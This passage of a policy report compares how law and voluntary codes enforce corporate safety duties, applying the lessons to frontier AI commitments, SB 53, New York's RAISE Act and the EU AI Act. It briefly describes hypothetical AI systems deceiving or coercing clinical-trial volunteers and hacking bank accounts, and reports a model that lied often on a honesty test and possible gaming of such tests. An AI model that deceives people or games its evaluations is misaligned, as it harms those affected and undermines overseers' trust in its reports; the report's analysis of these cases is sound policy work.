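Britain rewards companies more for their precautions than the United States does. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, in force since July 2011, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. The company has a complete defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In the $10 million example, an American compliance programme saves the company $6 million to $12 million. The British defence would spare it the entire fine and a criminal record.

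The reward is harder to count on, however, because a jury decides whether the procedures were adequate after they have failed to prevent a bribe. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment business with about thirty employees, was the first company to contest the point, and a jury convicted it in 2018. Skansen had general policies on honesty and controls on payments, and argued that a company of its size needed nothing more elaborate. It had reported the bribery itself. The judge imposed no punishment because the company no longer had any business or assets.

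Several large companies have instead negotiated deferred prosecution agreements, in which the prosecutor suspends the charge while the company pays a penalty and improves its procedures. A judge must approve the agreement, but no jury rules on the defence. Companies therefore have few court decisions to show them what "adequate" means, and the theory of vague standards predicts that some will do too much and others too little.

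Parliament has since extended the model to fraud. Since September 2025, a large organization has been criminally liable if an employee or agent commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures. As with bribery, the authorities cannot punish an organization for lacking procedures until someone commits the underlying crime. Evaluating either law will be hard, because companies hide bribery and fraud, and the number of prosecutions depends on prosecutors' resources as well as on companies' conduct.

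### Programmes that exist on paper

Krawiec mainly objects that a company can engage in "cosmetic compliance," copying the visible parts of a good programme without changing what its employees do. A judge can easily check that a company has a code of conduct, a training schedule and a hotline, but not whether employees who use the hotline suffer for it. A company that profits from illegal conduct can therefore buy the visible parts, reduce its liability and continue the conduct. Honest companies also waste money, because they must buy the same programme to avoid harsh treatment if an employee breaks the law. Krawiec accepts, however, that most managers probably do want to prevent violations.

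Employment discrimination law shows how this can happen. In 1999 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can avoid punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if it made good-faith efforts to obey the law. Employers began to offer their written policies and diversity training as proof of those efforts. Many courts found this insufficient, but in 2003 a federal appeals court accepted it from a hospital with an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance procedure and a training programme. Lawyers for employees responded by asking how much employers had spent on training and what the sessions covered. Those questions are better than asking whether a policy exists, but the answers still measure an employer's effort rather than how much discrimination occurs.

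In the evidence Krawiec reviewed, the programmes the guidelines recommend did not correlate with less misconduct. That evidence included work by McKendall and colleagues (2002) on violations of workplace safety law. Weaver and colleagues (1999) found that support from top managers mattered more than outside pressure such as the guidelines, and that such pressure tended to produce ethics codes that companies did not integrate into their work.

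As in the malpractice studies, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that compliance programmes don't work, because companies with more violations have more reason to adopt one. But legislatures that offer lower penalties to companies with programmes are assuming that the programmes work, and Krawiec fairly pointed out that nobody had shown this.

Australia's competition regulator promoted compliance programmes to influence more businesses than it could take to court. Parker and Nielsen, in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* (2006), surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses to find out whether they had adopted the recommended systems. Many had done so only partially or symbolically, although businesses that had faced enforcement action tended to have done more. The businesses described their own systems, so the survey probably overstates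 how good they were. It also provides more evidence about which systems companies had than about how often they broke the law.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A voluntary industry code resembles a frontier AI safety commitment more closely than a sentencing discount does, because the companies write the promise themselves. The American chemical industry adopted one of the best-known codes, Responsible Care, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

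Every member of the main trade association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to reduce waste continually, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

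In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used the emissions reports that federal law requires from factories, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

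Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, they found no clear difference, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this comparison. None of their tests showed that membership made companies improve faster.

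Toxicity-weighted emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half. King and Lenox found that non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their previous rate. They suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to non-members. A trade association that counted only its own members' progress could still have presented the code as a success.

Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care also dealt with worker safety and emergency planning, where it may have done more good, but the study measures only toxic emissions.

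King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with the nuclear industry, whose own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects reactors. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered one shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had advantages over the chemical association, including fewer companies and less competition between them. King and Lenox concluded that industry codes may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance.

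The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In 2002 it replied to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* mentions a federal report that credited the study with helping to improve Responsible Care. The poor results therefore apply to the version without independent checks.

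The study was possible only because chemical plants had to publish their emissions whether or not they joined the code. King and Lenox thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without comparable data from every frontier developer, researchers could not tell whether those that make safety commitments behave differently from the rest.

### When companies keep their promises

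Some companies follow through on promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which ones improved their compliance after making such a promise.

Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. These results are compatible because a company under threat may promise whatever will end the threat, while regular inspections make any company less likely to neglect its promise. Companies that volunteered may also have already been more willing to improve, so the second result does not show that removing a threat would make a reluctant company more likely to keep its commitment.

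Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-police. Self-policing therefore worked least well at the facilities that most needed to improve. Secondary seat belt laws may similarly have left the riskiest drivers unbelted. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can support ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

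### Random workplace inspections

Studies of inspections usually have a selection problem, because regulators visit the most dangerous workplaces first. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which largely removes this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

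Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections reduced injuries by 9% and lowered the costs of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

Both groups had the same safety duties and faced the same fines for breaking them. Californian employers must also have workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work regardless of fault, and many pay higher premiums if their workers make more claims. The inspections therefore prevented injuries that neither the possibility of a fine nor the cost of compensation had prevented. This is some of the best evidence that actively enforcing a direct duty prevents more harm than only making companies pay for it.

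The uninspected workplaces had both direct and indirect duties, so the experiment does not compare the two. It also does not separate the effect of a fine from that of an inspector pointing out a hazard the manager had missed. The total effect of the inspection programme may be larger than 9%, because workplaces that were not picked may also have become safer in case an inspector came.

Workplace inspectors have advantages that an inspector of AI models would lack. They can see a missing guard on a saw, and they know from many past injuries that guards work. Researchers can also detect a 9% fall in injuries among a few hundred workplaces because injuries are common, but they could not measure a similar fall in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

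### The wider evidence on corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It divided the methods into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the methods used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, though not consistently across all types of study. Combinations also reduced offending. The review recommended a mix of methods similar to the "responsive regulation" advocated by the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which regulators start with persuasion and move to penalties if it fails.

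The result is evidence against relying on indirect enforcement, and also against relying on direct penalties that nobody enforces, such as those in the Texas face scan law during its first thirteen years. If a legislature creates a fine for skipping a safety test but doesn't pay for inspectors, it may get little more compliance than if it had left enforcement to lawsuits.

The evidence behind the review is uneven. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praised the review team as diligent and systematic, but noted that the available studies were limited for most of its tests. The evaluation organization 3ie has low confidence in the article by Schell-Busey and colleagues but high confidence in the same team's longer version, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). The search for that version ended in summer 2012, so it omits more than a decade of newer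 research. Corporate crime is also a very broad category, and a method that deters price-fixing may do nothing for safety. For safety duties, the randomized Californian inspections are stronger evidence than the combined estimate.

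## How the law now enforces frontier AI safety commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. As in the early years of Responsible Care, the companies wrote their own rules, and no authority could punish them for breaking one.

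Since then, California and New York have turned much the same promise into a legal duty, and the European Union has imposed duties of its own. The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises.

### Promises without a penalty

A company isn't liable for breaking a Seoul commitment, but it can be liable for lying about the breach, because consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements and securities law forbids misleading investors. Neither prohibition applies to a company that openly abandons a commitment, because it deceives nobody. Even when a company does lie, the US Federal Trade Commission generally needs an order against the company before it can seek fines for deception, and investors have to show that the lie cost them money.

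The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is no stronger in law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times, in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), reported that the terms include protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

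webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left the door open to later legislation. For now, as Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes, the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

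The independent audits are the most useful part of the accord, since the original Responsible Care had no outside checks. An auditor's report could also become evidence in a lawsuit. But no authority can fine a company under the accord for ignoring its auditor's findings.

### Fines for breaking a published framework

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets the state penalize a developer for breaching its own safety framework without proving that anyone was hurt. It applies to "large frontier developers," meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If one "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework," the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million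 per violation.

A frontier commitment in California is therefore a directly sanctioned duty, but the penalty is very small. The hypothetical developer could save $10 million by skipping its safety test, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the attorney general were certain to find out. Deterring it would take fines for at least ten violations, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. Releasing one model without five promised tests could be one violation or five.

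The developer also controls what it has to comply with. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law sets no thresholds of its own. A developer that foresees a breach can rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

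SB 53 does more about detection, which is usually the weak point of a direct fine. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

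SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But these duties may matter only if someone sues the company for another reason.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law the following March. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows SB 53. It too penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, even if no harm results, and exempts smaller developers from these penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

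The amendment removed most of the act's force. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. A $10 million fine would at least have equalled the cost of the hypothetical test. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which had applied whatever developers' own frameworks allowed.

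In return, New York gained a new office in its financial regulator, which will administer the act, charge large developers for the cost, and be able to write further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size.

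Both states leave other legal claims intact, so a plaintiff can still raise a developer's breach of its framework in a negligence suit. New York's act creates no private right to sue over a violation, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence and offering the violation as evidence. A Californian plaintiff could also argue that breaching the framework is negligence per se, since the statute now requires compliance with it. The developer would reply that the legislature's declared intent was "to create more transparency," not to set a standard of care. The plaintiff could answer that the same sentence of the statute also says safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

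### The EU's fines and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI developers regardless of what they have promised. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations) to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026.

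Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If skipping a test saved this company €10 million, a 1.7% chance of the maximum fine would make testing cheaper. The Commission will rarely impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it, €60 million, would be more than sixty times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, even if no one has been hurt.

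Developers' voluntary promises gain legal weight under the EU AI Act through the code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its safety chapter contains detailed commitments on testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they meet the Act's duties, while others have to show compliance another way.

Breaking the code is not itself an infringement, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act. A company that ignored a commitment but controlled the risk by other means would have a defence. Under Article 101, however, the Commission must take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. The article doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat them as a possible mitigating factor, but an authority could equally argue for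 a higher fine because a company that signed a commitment and then ignored it knew what it should have done.

The reduction alone is a weak incentive. If the company with a €20 billion turnover has a 2% yearly chance of a €200 million fine, and following the code would cut that fine by a quarter, the reduction is worth €1 million a year. The code matters more because it is the easiest way to satisfy a duty that has its own large fine. This also distinguishes it from the codes under the GDPR, which few companies have used.

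| Instrument | What the company must do | Cost of a breach | Who can act | Is harm needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework and release nothing above its risk thresholds | None of its own | No authority | Not applicable |
| White House accord, 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None of its own | No authority | Not applicable |
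| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Up to $1m per violation | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Up to $1m, then up to $3m per violation | State attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, and limits on sale | European Commission | No |
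| EU code of practice, 2025 | Follow the measures it signed up to | No separate fine, but affects a fine under the Act | European Commission | No, but a breach of the Act is |

### What federal pre-emption would change

A valid federal law would override either state law if the two conflicted, as SB 53 acknowledges in its closing provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that federal agencies could challenge both laws under an executive order that directs them to contest state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

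Congress could pre-empt state laws directly, and several proposals are under discussion. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) records a March proposal to pre-empt state AI laws in general. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have restricted state regulation for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That bill is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and neither state law has lost its force.

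According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk. It would replace some of that state authority with a federal power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties would reach $10 million per violation per day, with each day's maximum ten times California's, but only for developers that defied an emergency order. Because the bar applies to new obligations, whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive would depend on how the final text treats laws already in force.

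Whether Congress also blocks tort suits matters just as much. If it overrode the state penalties without enacting an equivalent, a company's framework would again matter mainly in lawsuits after harm. If it blocked those lawsuits too, American developers would have only voluntary commitments like the ones they made in Seoul.

### The fight over SB 1047

California had already debated whether to punish developers before or after harm. In 2024 its legislature considered SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

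The version of SB 1047 before the Assembly that summer would have let the attorney general seek penalties for any violation, even if nothing had gone wrong, and would have created a state division to oversee developers. In its analysis, *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a strong framework for effective oversight" and proposed outside audits from 2028.

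Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in a July 2024 letter to replace the bill's directly penalized safety duty with one enforced indirectly. The state would drop penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm and hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the company's safety plan would count in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

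Its main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Safety testing was a young science, and officials with little experience of frontier models might write current methods into law or make companies spend time on useless ones. Developers that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to find better methods, and would compete to have a plan that compared well with others'. This is Shavell's argument that liability makes use of what companies know and regulators don't.

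The reply also follows from Shavell, because the bill dealt with harms that a developer might be unable to pay for, and the threat of liability is weakest for such harms. A penalty imposed after mass casualties also comes too late to protect the victims.

Anthropic had a good case against letting officials write detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against all penalties before harm occurs, because a state can let a developer choose its own precautions and still fine it for not taking them. To impose such a fine, officials have to compare the company's conduct with its own document, which takes much less expertise than designing a test. They may still struggle when the document is technical or vague.

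Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. In August 2024 the legislature removed the new division and limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release. A court judging reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

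Under the remaining penalties, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and a later one up to 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

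Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost. He objected that it might miss a small but dangerous model while giving the public a false sense of security. The veto therefore did not resolve when penalties should apply. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a new policy, and SB 53 followed.

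SB 53 has small penalties that can apply before any harm occurs and hardly depend on the quality of the developer's safety plan. This reverses the compromise in the amended SB 1047, which made the plan's quality relevant but had large penalties that mostly applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so its objection in 2024 was evidently not to every penalty before harm. It probably cared more about the size of the penalty and who chose the precautions.

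### Proposals to make developers liable

Several scholars and campaigners would instead strengthen liability. Gabriel Weil makes the most ambitious proposal in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Weil would make developers strictly liable for harm from the most advanced systems and add punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that cause harm small enough to compensate but reveal a risk of something much worse.

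In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and they suffer serious side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system that will deceive people to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might do more damage than any company could pay for. Weil would charge the developer for that risk while someone can still sue and the company can still pay.

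The basic calculation is

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm nobody could pay for) ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $400 billion in harm, of which the developer could pay $20 billion. The harm it could not pay for has an expected value of $38 million. If there is a 1% chance of a near miss that leads to a successful suit, the award in that suit should be $3.8 billion. The developer then expects to pay $38 million for a near miss and $2 million for the catastrophe, which together equal the full expected harm of $40 million. A test that halves both risks is worth $20 million to the developer, compared with $1 million without the award, so it will pay $10 million for the test.

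In theory, this solves the judgment-proof problem better than any ordinary liability rule. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, the award would be 380 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten times the harm or more will be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, so a legislature would probably have to change the law.

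The developer might also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. In the example, a cheap filter that caught nine in ten small deceptions would save $34 million in expected punitive damages, even if it left the flaw in place. A court could correct for this by awarding ten times as much after each remaining near miss, but it would have to know that near misses had become rarer because of the filter and not because the flaw had been fixed. Weil accepts that the award should depend on how far the same precautions reduce the risks of both near misses and catastrophes, which is the right principle but very hard to apply.

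Courts acting on their own are unlikely to adopt even the first half of the proposal. Strict liability already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts hesitate to add new activities and rarely apply this kind of liability to dangerous objects a company has already sold.

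The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or $1 billion in property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

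The bill sensibly addresses two problems raised in earlier sections. It would void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under the bill, and it would exempt businesses that only use or resell a model. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them that can pay. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

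The bill leaves a large gap in deterrence. It imposes liability only for harm above the threshold and doesn't require developers to hold insurance or assets. It therefore covers only the disasters that a developer is least able to pay for, and leaves near misses to existing law. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for attacks on infrastructure, but the bill creates no duty of precaution that a developer could breach before harm occurs. The drafting also needs work, since several provisions depend on the term "high-capability AI model," which the bill never defines.

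Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and make it easier to prove. Ramakrishnan objects to product liability partly because it concerns what a company supplies to others, so it fits badly when thieves copy poorly guarded model weights or a model does damage inside the developer's own offices. Ramakrishnan also objects to treating the model like an employee whose employer pays for its wrongs, because a court would then have to decide what counts as carelessness in an AI system.

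Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine." If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could reach a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. Under the doctrine, the account holders wouldn't have to identify a test that the developer skipped. Ramakrishnan would also let people recover for some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law usually doesn't cover.

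The doctrine would remove one of the hardest parts of a victim's case. It might also make developers less tempted to avoid looking for dangers, because a developer with no testing records would have little to show the jury. It would help less in the worm example, where the model followed a criminal's instructions, and it would not increase what a bankrupt developer can pay. Ramakrishnan doesn't rely on tort law to solve that last problem, and concludes that government or independent experts urgently need power to check developers' work in advance.

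The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that tort law should have so large a role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer to meet their standards. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball worries that juries in fifty states, deciding case by case and years after the fact, would otherwise set technical policy for a technology that anyone can use for almost anything.

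The evidence on vague standards gives Ball's criticism some support. Doctors often respond to malpractice law with defensive procedures, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable claims settle, so courts produce few rulings for developers to learn from. Ball's remedy is riskier, because a complete liability shield removes the legal reason to exceed the certifier's standard, and private certifiers competing for clients are tempted to be lenient, as insurers are. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax certifier's licence, but recognizing lax certification would take much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to spare officials from needing.

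### Product liability in Europe

The EU will soon hold developers to stricter liability than most American courts have. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user installs it or uses it online. The manufacturer is strictly liable for damage caused by a defect.

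Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that the claimant did not use for work. A family whose photographs were erased by the worm might have a claim, but a hospital that lost its records would not. Lost income alone doesn't count either. A court might also decide that a model is not defective just because a criminal used it.

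The victim still has to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore lead to a fine and also make a private claim easier to win, although courts have yet to decide which of the duties on general-purpose models count as safety requirements. Breaking a commitment in the code of practice doesn't trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary. But a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and public claims about safety may raise that expectation, because courts consider how the company presented the product.

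The directive also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for dangers. A manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed. This exemption depends on what science could have discovered, so a developer cannot qualify for it by choosing not to run a test that others knew how to run.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered many of the remaining cases. It dealt with claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. If a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts would in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output, which would have removed much of the causation problem that weakens negligence suits. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of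 agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on each country's own law.

### Why promises may become vaguer

When the law holds a company to its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. A framework under SB 53 could say "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for biological risks," which is easy to enforce, or "We will take appropriate steps to assess biological risks," which is almost impossible to break. A careful company that makes the specific promise therefore runs a greater legal risk than a careless one that makes the vague promise.

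California's fine is probably too small to cause much of this. If a developer had a 20% chance of violating a specific promise each year and the attorney general discovered half of all violations, the expected fines would be at most $100,000 a year. Lawsuits are the larger risk, since a broken promise could help a plaintiff win billions of dollars. New York's courts reduced that risk when they held that breaking an internal rule stricter than ordinary care cannot be a basis for liability. The RAISE Act does not settle whether that protection still applies when a statute requires the company to follow the rule.

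Legislators can limit the problem by deciding what a promise must contain. The EU does this most fully, because Article 55 obliges a developer to reduce systemic risks even if its own framework commits it to nothing. The amended SB 1047 would instead have let a court judge the quality of a developer's plan, compare it with other developers' plans, and hold vagueness against the company. SB 53 includes no similar comparison for the attorney general to make.

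New York made a smaller correction. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York may therefore be able to fine a large developer for publishing only generalities, even if it has broken no promise in the document. The state's new office doesn't clearly have the power to dictate the thresholds, but it can require developers to publish more about how they set and apply them.

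## How AI developers have responded to commitments, lawsuits and penalties

The Seoul commitments were in place for about a year and a half before SB 53 introduced the first penalties for breaking promises of this kind. That is long enough to see which companies kept their commitments without legal enforcement.

Twenty companies eventually signed. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety policy, so at least eight signatories had not done the simplest thing they promised. Some of those eight may not build frontier models any more. The policies that did appear also vary in what they contain:

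| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for releasing a model | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A third of the published policies don't say when the company would stop developing a model that is too dangerous, although stopping is the most expensive part of the Seoul promise.

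Not all twelve policies resulted from the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and other companies followed before it began. The companies with the best policies may have signed because signing required little they weren't already doing.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was about half the available points. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. But the grades are based on what companies disclose, and a company that protects its weights well has good reason not to explain how, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security.

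### Two promises that became inconvenient

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made one of the few promises precise enough to check. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The case comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such breaches. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%.

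An outsider can't tell from that second score alone whether the threshold worked. xAI may have made the model more honest, or it may have trained or tested the model until it just passed.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a given level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead."

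Competition is a plausible explanation, and the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He wrote that the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting to them could force a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise, like liability, gives a developer a reason not to find that its models are dangerous.

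No authority could punish Anthropic for the change, and customers do not seem to have done so either, since the company's revenue kept growing through 2026. The promise may still have shaped how Anthropic tested models and prepared safeguards for more than two years, but it lasted only as long as the company was willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping it.

### What companies published under SB 53

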